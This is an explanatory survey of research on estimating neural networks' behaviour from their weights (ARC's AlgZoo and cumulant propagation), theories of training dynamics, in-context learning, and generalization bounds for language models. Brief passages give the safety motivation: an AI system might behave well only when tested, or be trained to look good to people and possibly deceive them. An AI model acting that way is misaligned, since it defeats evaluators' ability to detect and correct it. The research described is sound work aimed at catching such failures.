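The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, bases its research on this idea. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes the goal as "mechanistic" estimation, which deduces a network's average behaviour from its weights without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on 100 test inputs. Sampling would give an estimate close to 1. A mechanistic estimator with no explanation for the 1s would correct its estimate only for those 100 inputs, so for inputs of $n$ bits it would estimate an average of $100/2^n$. This is badly wrong if the network always outputs 1. ARC believes that in that case a short explanation of the pattern must exist, and that the estimator would need it to get the right answer.

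ARC is this strict because an AI system might behave well whenever it is tested, or fail too rarely for tests to catch. Suppose a disaster happens only if three conditions are all met, and each has a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the disaster has a probability of $10^{-18}$. Estimating this directly would take about $10^{18}$ samples, while estimating the three conditions separately would take about three million. But if the conditions always occur together, the true probability is $10^{-6}$, a trillion times higher, so an accurate estimate also depends on correctly analyzing how the conditions are related.

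### The matching sampling principle

Estimating a network's average output from $N$ random runs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by $N$. ARC's conjecture, which it calls the matching sampling principle, is that a mechanistic estimator with a suitable explanation of the network can always do at least as well using about the same amount of computation. The explanation can be roughly as long as the list of weights, and people don't need to understand it. It must help answer many different questions about the network, because an explanation for only one question could just state the answer. The conjecture is not fully formal because ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic".

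The argument for the conjecture is that large deviations from a simple estimate must have a cause. For example, a program with 100 input bits and one output bit might output 1 on 49% of inputs, when a simple estimate would be 50%. About 10,000 random samples would reveal the difference. The cause might be that only the first 10 bits affect the output, and that 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. Given which bits matter, an estimator can check these combinations and get the exact answer.

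But an explanation may exist without anyone being able to find it. One of ARC's researchers, writing in 2026 in a personal capacity, notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one can learn more from reading its code than from running it. If someone scrambled a network's weights like this, studying the finished weights would be hopeless. ARC therefore wants to record each piece of structure as it forms during training, using an amount of computation at most proportional to that of training. So far, ARC has succeeded mainly with random objects, such as random logical formulas and matrices.

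### Three tiny networks

*AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC's *AlgZoo* post, from January 2026, discusses three of them in detail. They read a sequence of numbers one at a time and have to give the position of the second-largest. After each number $x$, the network updates a short list of neurons $h$ by the rule

$$h_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h + w x),$$

where $W$ is a matrix and $w$ a vector of weights. Another matrix turns the final $h$ into a score for each position.

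The smallest has two neurons, 10 weights and sequences of two numbers, so it has to find the smaller one. ARC also gives a version with hand-picked weights that always works. Its first neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h_1 + h_2 + x)$ and its second computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2 - x)$, starting from $h = (0, 0)$. After the first number $x_0$, the difference $h_1 - h_2$ equals $x_0$. After the second number $x_1$, the neurons therefore hold

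$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1).$$

The score for the first position is the first neuron's output minus the second's, which equals $x_1 - x_0$. The score for the second position is $x_0 - x_1$. For the inputs 3 and 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly chooses the first position.

The trained network is a slightly distorted version of this. Its second score minus its first has the form $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, with positive coefficients that differ between six wedge-shaped regions of the plane. In four regions, it is enough to know which coefficient is larger to show that the answer is always right. In the other two, the coefficients would have to be equal, and they differ by about 1 part in $2^{11} = 2{,}048$. In each of these regions, the network is therefore wrong in a sliver with an angle of about half of 1/2,048 radians. The inputs come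 from a normal distribution that is the same in every direction, so the error rate is the share of the full circle that the two slivers take up:

$$\frac{1/2{,}048}{2\pi} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

This is very close to the measured error rate. The calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate such a small rate.

ARC uses "surprise accounting" to judge whether this counts as full understanding. Confirming something that had a 1 in $2^k$ chance of being true adds $k$ bits of surprise. The total includes the surprise from the checks in the explanation and from whatever it leaves unexplained. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the weights.

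For the 10-weight network, checking the signs of the weights takes 10 bits, and checking whether each of the four entries of $W$ is larger or smaller than 1 in absolute value takes 4 more. Comparing the coefficients in four regions takes another 4 bits, and confirming that two pairs of coefficients agree to 1 part in $2^{11}$ takes 22, for a total of 40. ARC did not measure how much optimisation training used, but judges it plausible that the amount was similar, because training probably had to make those coefficients almost equal.

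The next network has four neurons and 32 weights, takes sequences of three numbers, and is right 98.5% of the time. Even at this size, checking every region one by one would be too laborious to count as an explanation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. Their estimate was about as efficient as sampling, and they think they "more-or-less" understand the network. They also built a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

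The third network has 16 neurons, 432 weights and sequences of ten numbers, and its accuracy is 95.3%. The researchers understand five of its neurons fairly well. For example, one pair follows approximately the rules

$$u_{\text{new}} = u + v, \qquad v_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - u - v).$$

For the sequence 3, 1, 5, the pair $(u, v)$ goes from (0, 0) to (0, 3), (3, 0) and (3, 2). The sum $u + v$ is always the largest number so far (or 0 if all are negative), and $u$ is the largest before the latest number. Other neurons track the largest number with one position left out. Leaving out the largest number gives the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build by hand a 22-neuron network that is 99% accurate.

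However, most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and the researchers couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the handmade version. They also had no good way to handle their approximation errors, which grow as they add more neurons. As a result, they couldn't use their partial understanding to estimate the network's accuracy well.

ARC challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that estimates this accuracy as efficiently as random sampling. To rule out lucky guesses, the method must work on average across versions of the network with noise added to the weights. None of the posts listed on ARC's website by November 2026 contains a solution, and no published solution was found elsewhere.

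### Wide networks with random weights

ARC has made more progress with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) considered MLPs with several hidden layers, random weights, and inputs drawn from a normal distribution. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network from its weights.

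Their method describes the values in each layer by cumulants. The first cumulant of a quantity is its mean and the second is its variance. Joint cumulants describe how several neurons vary together, and the simplest is the covariance of two neurons. A normal distribution has no cumulants beyond the second order, so the higher ones measure how far a distribution is from normal. The algorithm, called cumulant propagation, works as follows:

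1. It starts with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations.
2. At each weight matrix, it works out the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the previous values.
3. At each ReLU, it approximates the function with a short series of polynomials and uses this to estimate the new cumulants.
4. After the last layer, it returns the estimated means.

Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 + 4x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal inputs. The weighted sum has mean 0 and variance $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$, so its standard deviation is 5. If a normal variable has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, its ReLU has mean $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which is about 1.99 here. The calculation uses no sample inputs. In later layers the sums are only approximately normal, and the higher cumulants correct for the difference.

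The algorithm has to stop at some order $K$, because the number of joint cumulants grows quickly with the order. With 256 neurons, there are $256^3$, or about 16.8 million, entries of order 3 and about 4.3 billion of order 4, although many are duplicates. A compressed representation avoids storing all of them.

The researchers also had to treat a neuron's variance differently from its covariance with other neurons. In a wide network, the covariance between two neurons is small, so approximating it causes little error, but a neuron's variance stays large at any width. When the researchers dropped this distinction, the error no longer shrank as the network got wider.

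For a network of width $n$ and fixed depth, one run takes about $n^2$ operations, so reaching a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ by sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm needs only

$$O\!\left(\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

which is faster by a factor of the width. The theorem requires $\varepsilon^2$ to be at most a constant times $1/n^2$, so the advantage applies only when someone wants a fairly precise answer. It also assumes polynomial activation functions, which exclude ReLU. The error is an average over random weights, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any individual network.

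The researchers tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256 and compared the results with about 17 billion sample runs. For the same number of operations, the method's mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling when it used fourth-order cumulants, though the researchers expect it to outperform sampling again at greater widths. Counting operations makes the method look somewhat more efficient than it is, because minor steps take up most of the running time in the current code.

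The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. The researchers changed the output so that its average was the probability of exceeding a threshold. They then estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. That many samples would usually include no such event.

### Why trained networks and real text are harder

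These methods suit random weights because the weights are unrelated to each other. Training makes them depend on each other, so errors that would cancel in a random network may add up in a trained one. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, which worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. One possible reason they give is that the guarantees don't cover partly trained networks. They suggest splitting a trained network's weights into a structured part and a random part, but leave the details to future work. Someone could also choose weights to mislead the estimator, which would not be possible with a sound verifier.

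ARC hopes to understand random networks first and then follow how each training step changes them. When it announced a contest in 2026, ARC acknowledged that estimation from the weights is challenging for trained networks "even for tiny models". The contest used random networks, because the known methods break down as depth grows. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the networks in the last phase were 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and submissions closed on 17 October 2026. The compute limit would have allowed about 65,000 sample runs per network.

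The ARC researcher who discussed scrambled programs says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure in a network and use it to improve an estimate. The researcher says that continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag". The work on MLPs also has yet to be extended to transformers.

Cumulant propagation is also hard to apply to real text, because it starts from a formula for the input distribution and text has none. No analysis of a network's weights can determine how often people will ask it for help with homework. The ARC researcher proposes to learn the input distribution from samples and to analyse only the network mechanistically. For example, if the inputs follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean, one can estimate the mean from samples and deduce the rest. The reasoning is that training has optimised the network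 to look good to people, and possibly to deceive them, whereas the data has not been optimised in this way. This reasoning is weaker for a public chatbot, since some users write prompts specifically to make it fail. The researcher says ARC has spent very little time on the problem of real data.

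## Mathematical theories of the training process

ARC's plan to follow how each training step changes a network depends on a theory of what those steps do. Even a network with two weights shows why this is hard. Suppose it multiplies its input by $b$ and then by $a$, and training should make it return the input unchanged. For the input 1, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac12(1-ab)^2.$$

This loss is not convex, because it is zero at $a = b = 1$ and at $a = b = -1$ but ½ halfway between them. The weights are also coupled, because the slope in the direction of $a$ is $-b(1-ab)$, which depends on $b$. The result depends on the starting point too. From $a = b = 0.01$, small gradient steps lead to the solution $a = b = 1$. From $a = 0.01$ and $b = -0.01$, they lead to $a = b = 0$, where the slope is zero and training stops with the task unlearned. A random start almost never leads there, but a proof that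 training succeeds has to account for this case.

The same problems arise in a language model, which has billions of weights. Its training also depends on text whose distribution has no known formula, and on settings such as the learning rate (the step size $\eta$), the batch size (the number of examples per step) and the scale of the random starting weights. Theorists therefore study simpler or infinitely large networks, or track only a few summary quantities.

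### Networks without nonlinear functions

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row, with no ReLU or other nonlinear function in between. The two-weight network is the smallest example. If the steps are very small, gradient descent closely follows a smooth path called gradient flow:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a(1-ab).$$

Weights that start equal stay equal. The network's output for the input 1 is then $u = a^2$, and

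$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2a\,\frac{da}{dt} = 2u(1-u).$$

While $u$ is small, it grows slowly because its growth rate is proportional to $u$. From $a = b = 0.01$, the output takes 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1, but only 2.2 more to reach 0.9. The loss stalls near ½ and then drops. Starting both weights at 0.0001 instead of 0.01 doubles the time to the halfway point, from 4.6 to 9.2. A single weight $w$ with the loss ½(1 − w)² changes fastest at the start, so the stall comes from multiplying two small weights.

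Larger linear networks can produce a series of such jumps. Simon and colleagues describe a 2014 result by Saxe and others, who solved the training equations for uncorrelated inputs with equal variance and starting weights aligned with the task. Training then splits into independent components, and the network learns the stronger ones first. For a component of strength $s$, the strength learned so far, $u$, follows $du/dt = 2u(s-u)$. Starting from $u = 0.0001$, a component of strength 3 is half learned after 1.7 units of time and one of strength 1 after 4.6.

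Nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones, but a similar loss curve doesn't prove that the cause is the same. A linear network can't compute the larger of two numbers, however many layers it has, and real text doesn't satisfy the conditions on the inputs. Researchers have also solved some nonlinear models. According to Simon and colleagues, each of these models captures only part of what happens in training, and no common framework has emerged.

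### Infinitely wide networks

A network can become easier to analyse as its number of neurons $n$ grows, because the average over all neurons becomes predictable. What happens in this limit depends on how the output is scaled. Take $n$ copies of the two-weight network, with random starting weights of typical size 1, and train the combined output

$$f = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i b_i$$

to equal 1. Each weight has little influence, but the effects of all the small changes add up. For large $n$, the output follows $df/dt = 2(1-f)$, so the error shrinks steadily and there is no stall. A typical weight changes by only about $0.7/\sqrt n$, or 0.0007 with a million neurons.

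This is an example of the neural tangent kernel (NTK) limit. Because the weights $\theta$ stay so close to their starting values $\theta_0$, a linear approximation can replace the network:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The approximation can still be a complicated function of the input $x$, but it is linear in the weights. With a squared-error loss, training becomes a convex problem with an exact solution, which depends on the kernel

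$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0).$$

The kernel measures how strongly a training step on the input $x'$ affects the output for $x$. It stays fixed during training, so a theorist can calculate the final function directly and, given the structure of the data, estimate its expected error on new inputs.

The drawback is that training barely changes the network's features, meaning its internal activations, from what they were with random weights. Dividing the sum by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$, and raising the learning rate by a factor of $n$ to compensate, gives a different limit. In the example, a typical weight now changes by about 0.47, however large $n$ is. Neurons can then adapt to the data, so theorists call this the feature-learning limit.

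Finite networks show the same contrast. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network with 200 ReLU neurons learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its neurons' weights grew and clustered around the three directions the smaller network used. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

NTK theory often overestimates how many examples a real network needs, because it leaves out feature learning. It may better describe fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models stay close to the linear approximation during fine-tuning. The feature-learning limit is more relevant to the main stage of training but much harder to solve.

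Both limits leave a gap between infinite and real networks. A language model's width is in the thousands, while its corpus may have trillions of tokens. A theory that fixes the amount of data and lets the width grow can describe a network that fits all its data perfectly, but it doesn't capture the scaling law by which loss falls regularly with model size. For depth, theorists can shrink each layer's contribution in proportion to 1/depth or to 1/√depth, and transformers scaled in these two ways converge to different solutions. Many theorists believe that real networks are noisy approximations of infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this the "Discretization Hypothesis" and say that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it.

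### Learning rates for larger models

The feature-learning limit led to a practical method called Maximal Update Parametrization (μP), which scales the starting weights and learning rates so that features change by a similar amount at every width. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) gives the rule for Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. The learning rate for matrices is inversely proportional to the width, and the rate for vectors stays constant. Developers can't afford to train a very large model many times to find the best learning rate, so *Tensor Programs V* (2022) used μP to transfer settings tuned on a small model directly to a large one.

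*Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) reports on four models with 0.24 to 8.02 billion weights, all with 48 layers but with different widths. The researchers tried eight learning rates on each, and the same μP setting was best for all four. Neighbouring rates differed by a factor of between 1.7 and 3, so the test could have missed a smaller shift in the optimum. The runs were also short, at 1.3 billion tokens, compared with trillions for Olmo 3. This matters because *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that μP transfers the best peak learning rate across widths but not across training lengths. Longer runs need lower rates, and under the paper's cube-root rule, a run eight times as long would use half the rate.

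Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, gave the first proof of this kind of transfer, for deep linear networks with a squared-error loss. After one step of gradient descent, the output is a polynomial in the learning rate:

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \phi_1\eta + \phi_2\eta^2 + \dots + \phi_L\eta^L,$$

where $L$ is the number of trained layers. As the width $n$ grows, $f_0$ and all the coefficients after $\phi_1$ shrink to zero, while $\phi_1$ approaches a fixed number. The loss therefore becomes a simple parabola in $\eta$. For a single training example whose $d$ input numbers have an average square of 1, the best learning rate approaches $1/L$, or 0.25 for four layers. The typical distance from this limit is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so making the network four times as wide halves the bound.

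With the standard scaling, the last layer's starting weights are larger than under μP by a factor of about $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the width. The effect of the first step therefore grows with the width, so the best learning rate shrinks towards zero. Hayou also proved that under μP, for any fixed number of steps, the best learning rate converges as the width grows. The proof doesn't cover attention, nonlinear functions or Adam.

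Convergence at infinite width also doesn't explain why settings tuned on a small model work well on a larger one. If the best learning rate stabilised only at a width of a million, tuning a small model would be useless. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) confirms in artificial examples that convergence alone doesn't guarantee a large saving in computation. It conjectures that transfer works well when a few directions in the training process largely determine the best settings, and these directions stabilise at small widths.

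Another possibility is that transfer works in practice for a reason outside the theory. A training update changes each output of a layer by a sum of $n$ terms, which grows like $n$ if the update is aligned with the layer's inputs and like $\sqrt n$ if the two are unrelated. μP assumes alignment. *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) found, in experiments that included language models, that this assumption held only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, kept the changes comparable across widths. But *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) found scalings that transfer well without weight decay, and others that weight decay alone cannot stabilise. The method is useful, but nobody has fully explained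 why it works.

### The edge of stability

Gradient flow assumes very small steps. With larger ones, gradient descent can overshoot. Consider the loss $\tfrac12\lambda x^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature. Its slope is $\lambda x$, so one step gives

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \eta\lambda x = (1-\eta\lambda)\,x.$$

If $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, the factor $1-\eta\lambda$ is below −1, so $x$ changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. With $\eta = 0.1$, the threshold is 20. A curvature of 19 gives a factor of −0.9, and $x$ shrinks toward zero. A curvature of 21 gives −1.1, and after 100 steps $x$ is nearly 14,000 times as large as at the start.

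For a network, the corresponding quantity is the sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. Textbook theory suggests that training can work only while the sharpness stays below $2/\eta$. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and others found that when networks train on all their data at every step, the sharpness typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there. They called this regime the edge of stability. In it, the loss goes up and down from step to step but falls in the long run.

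The two-weight network shows why training need not blow up. Its loss is zero wherever $ab = 1$, and the sharpness at such a point is $a^2 + b^2$. At $a = 5$ and $b = 0.2$ this is about 25, above the threshold of 20 for $\eta = 0.1$. If training starts close by, at $b = 0.21$, the error $1-ab$ changes sign and grows by a factor of about 1.5 per step, and the loss climbs from 0.00125 to about 8. But each step also multiplies $a^2 - b^2$ by exactly

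$$1-\eta^2(1-ab)^2.$$

Large errors therefore bring the two weights closer in size, which lowers the sharpness of the solutions they can reach. After about 17 steps, the weights settle near $a = 3.57$ and $b = 0.28$, where the sharpness is about 12.8. Gradient flow does not have this effect, because it keeps $a^2 - b^2$ constant.

In real networks, training also tends to push the sharpness up, which nobody has fully explained. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, published at the 2025 ICLR conference, describe how the two effects balance. If the weights oscillate by an amount $x$ around their average position, the gradient contains an extra term, ½x²∇S, where $S$ is the sharpness. The oscillation therefore pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. Averaging over many steps gives the central flow:

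$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right].$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights and $\sigma^2$ for the average squared size of the oscillation. Below the edge, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the equation reduces to gradient flow. At the edge, only one value of $\sigma^2$ holds the sharpness at $2/\eta$:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2\,\nabla S\cdot(-\nabla L)}{\|\nabla S\|^2}.$$

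The theory therefore predicts both the average path of the weights and how strongly they will oscillate. In one experiment, a vision transformer with a learning rate of 0.01 reached the threshold of 200 after about 2,900 steps. From then on, the measured oscillations closely matched the predicted $\sigma^2$. The real weights stayed close to the central flow but moved far from the gradient flow. When several directions reach the edge together, a matrix replaces $\sigma^2$.

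Cohen and colleagues got good predictions for six kinds of small network, including a transformer that learned to sort. The predictions were worse with high learning rates, with ReLU, and with the cross-entropy loss that language models use. The theory also doesn't cover random batches or momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next), although language-model training normally uses both.

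The derivation of the central flow is not a proof. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) derives the same flow more systematically for a loss $g + \varepsilon h$, where $g$ forms a steep valley and $\varepsilon h$ a gentle slope along its floor. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, three processes separate into different timescales. The weights bounce between the valley walls at every step, the sharpness rises and falls over about $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ steps, and the weights drift along the valley over about $1/\varepsilon$ steps. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, these timescales are one, about 100 and about 10,000 steps. Berthier describes the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence, and notes that the prediction fails in some artificial examples. The central flow also smooths away the sharpness's initial overshoot above $2/\eta$, which a rival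 model in *Edge Flow* (2026) reproduces.

Language models often train near the edge of stability. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, with models of 43 to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and simulated further training at different learning rates. They first had to correct the approximation, because the loss always curved downwards in some directions. On a downward curve $-\tfrac12\mu x^2$, each step multiplies $x$ by $1+\eta\mu$, so without the correction the simulation would diverge at every learning rate. After the warm-up phase, this downward curvature was at most a tenth as strong as the largest upward curvature.

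With the correction, the simulation often stayed stable at the learning rate used in training but exploded at a slightly higher one. This pattern was less common with small batches, and it often stopped when the learning rate fell late in training. At very high learning rates, training went well beyond the edge and the final loss was worse. These results show the phenomenon occurs in language models, but Cai and colleagues did not test whether a central flow predicts the path of the models' weights.

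### Learning from examples in a prompt

Some theorists have used gradient descent to explain what a language model does after training. A model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) proposes that the model carries out gradient descent on a smaller, implicit model while it processes the prompt.

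For simple regression, the construction is short. Suppose the prompt contains $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and the task is to predict $y$ for a new $x$ with a linear rule $y = w \cdot x$. Starting from $w = 0$, one gradient step on half the average squared error gives the prediction

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

An attention layer without softmax can compute exactly this sum. It multiplies each example's score, $x_i \cdot x$, by $y_i$ and adds up the results. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), with $\eta = 0.4$ and a new input of 3, it computes 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, the right answer for the rule "double the input".

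This construction proves only that suitable weights exist. Finding them is a non-convex problem, as *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out. In experiments, attention-only transformers trained on random regression problems did learn weights that matched the construction, or behaved very similarly to gradient descent. But the researchers trained those networks on the same task they tested them on, whereas a language model is trained to predict ordinary text.

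In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) looked for the same mechanism in LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. At that size, the construction would require two of the attention matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, and the real ones are far less sparse. The construction also divides by the number of examples, so weights built for two examples would produce a step four times too large for a prompt with eight.

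Shen and colleagues also found that rearranging the examples in a prompt changed the model's predictions. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. The finding therefore rules out an exact match with ordinary gradient descent, but doesn't by itself rule out a version that uses one example at a time, which also depends on order. The model's output probabilities after reading examples also differed from those after fine-tuning on the same examples. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

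Earlier evidence for the equivalence came from a language model with 1.3 billion weights, whose internal activations seemed to change in similar directions when it read examples and when it was fine-tuned on them. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) found that the similarity measure was misleading, because two unrelated random changes could score 0.25 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. With a corrected measure, the average over five datasets was about 0.09 for both the trained model and an untrained one, which cannot learn from examples. On a second measure, which compares changes in attention scores, the trained model scored somewhat higher, with 0.22 against 0.15 for the untrained one.

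Deutch and colleagues also identified a structural mismatch between in-context learning and fine-tuning. In fine-tuning, the update to an early layer depends on all the layers after it. When a model reads a prompt, its early layers run before the later ones, so they cannot use information from them. A modified form of gradient descent, which updates each layer using only what is available at that layer, raised the average similarity to in-context learning over six datasets from 0.10 to 0.17. That is still low, but these measures compare in-context learning with fine-tuning of the whole model, so they could miss gradient descent on a small implicit model, which is what the regression proofs describe.

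## Proved limits on error with new text

Theories of training describe how gradient descent lowers the loss on the training text, but users send the model other text. A generalization bound is a proved limit on how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. Usually, the bound has the following form. If the training examples are independent draws from some distribution, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between the average loss on new examples from that distribution and the average loss on the training examples is below a certain number. The bound doesn't require a formula for the distribution, because the training examples provide evidence about it.

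Error on the training examples can understate error on new text, because training chooses the weights to fit those examples. Suppose 1,024 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins. On average, one of them gets all ten right, but that person can expect to get only five of the next ten right. Picking the best of many candidates makes the winner look better than it is, and a network has vastly more than 1,024 possible settings of its weights.

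### Networks that fit random labels

Classical bounds depend on how flexible a whole class of networks is, usually all the networks with one architecture. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best network in the class can fit labels chosen by coin toss. It is 1 if, however the coins land, some network in the class fits the labels perfectly. These measures give bounds that hold for every network in the class at once, which theorists call uniform convergence.

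Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how flexible real networks are. They replaced each label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with a random one of the ten classes, so there was no pattern linking images to labels. An image classifier with 1.6 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training images. On new images it scored 9.78%, about the same as guessing. With the real labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images but scored 85.75% on new ones. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted about a million random labels with 95.2% accuracy.

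The Rademacher complexity of such networks is therefore close to 1, and the resulting bound is vacuous. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels for $n$ inputs of $d$ numbers each. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 weights, a sixteenth of what their classifier had. Standard precautions against overfitting raised accuracy on new images by only three or four percentage points, so they don't explain the good results with real labels either.

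In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued that uniform convergence is impossible for the class of large networks as a whole, because these networks can fit noise. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues cite this argument in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024) and describe the underlying problem. Some settings of the weights label both the training images and new images correctly, while others label only the training images correctly. A bound that covers every setting has to allow for the second kind. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) likewise concludes from the noise-fitting experiment that deep networks generalize well without forming a simple class. A useful bound therefore has to depend on which network training found.

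### The compression bound

The two CIFAR-10 networks may differ in the length of their shortest description. A random label from ten classes carries about 3.3 bits of information, so a network that reproduces 50,000 of them cannot be compressed below about 166,000 bits. The network trained on real labels may have a much shorter description.

The compression bound uses this length. Take one network, chosen before anyone has seen the data, and $n$ independent examples. Let $\Delta$ be the range of the loss, from its smallest to its largest possible value. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the average loss on the examples is too low by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2nt^2/\Delta^2}$. There are at most $2^K$ networks with a description of $K$ bits, so the probability that this happens for any of them is at most $2^K e^{-2nt^2/\Delta^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving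 for $t$ gives

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \Delta\,\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The code that turns bits into networks has to be fixed before anyone sees the data. If $K$ is not also fixed in advance, the bound has a small extra term. The bound doesn't depend on the training method, and it depends on the number of weights only through $K$. For the network that memorised random labels, $K$ is at least about $3.3n$, so the square root is above 1 for any number of images and the bound is vacuous, as it should be for random labels.

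The bound is also vacuous for a large language model with uncompressed weights if each document counts as one example. With 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, $K$ is 1.12 trillion. For a billion documents, the square root is about 20, so the permitted gap is about 20 times the range of the loss. If two trillion tokens could count as independent examples, the square root would be about 0.44.

The formula also needs a finite range, but the loss $-\log p$ has no upper limit. Lotfi and colleagues solve this by mixing the model's probabilities with an even spread over the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary:

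$$p_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\alpha)\,p + \frac{\alpha}{V}.$$

No token then has a probability below $\alpha/V$. These papers use base-2 logarithms, so guessing evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary gives a loss of 15.62 bits. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the range is also about 15.6 bits, and smoothing adds at most 1 bit to the loss. With $\alpha = 0.1$, smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits, but the range grows to 18.8 bits. If the square root is 0.44, the permitted gap would be about 7 bits. For a model with a loss of 3 or 4 bits, that bound is no longer vacuous, but it is still very loose.

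### Documents as examples

Tokens in a text are not independent. "York" is much more likely after "New" than elsewhere, and a page's topic affects all its words. Lotfi and colleagues therefore treat each document as one example, with the average loss per token as its score. This makes the number of examples, $n$, much smaller, so the model has to be extremely compressible for the bound to be useful.

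The researchers trained models of GPT-2's design from scratch with a method called SubLoRA, which limits how the weights can change from their random starting values. The change to each matrix must be a product of two thin matrices. For a 768 × 768 matrix, which has 589,824 entries, two thin matrices of width 4 together have 6,144. A fixed random projection calculates these entries from a shorter list of numbers, which the researchers round to a few allowed values. Anyone with the random seed and this list can rebuild the model.

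For the version with 124 million weights, the bound was 12.12 bits, and the measured loss on new text was 10.53. The bound is quite tight, but the model is so bad that one sample of its writing begins "th he the startedt at its". An ordinary model of the same size had a measured loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound was 70.76, far above the loss from guessing. SubLoRA models with up to 849 million weights also had bounds of about 12 bits, so a larger model did not need a longer description.

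### Tokens as examples

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) later found a way to count tokens instead of documents as data points. Their method subtracts the model's loss on each token from the loss expected given the preceding text. Whatever that text was, the difference is zero on average. The running total therefore behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, where the gambler can choose each stake after seeing the earlier rounds but cannot expect to gain from any round.

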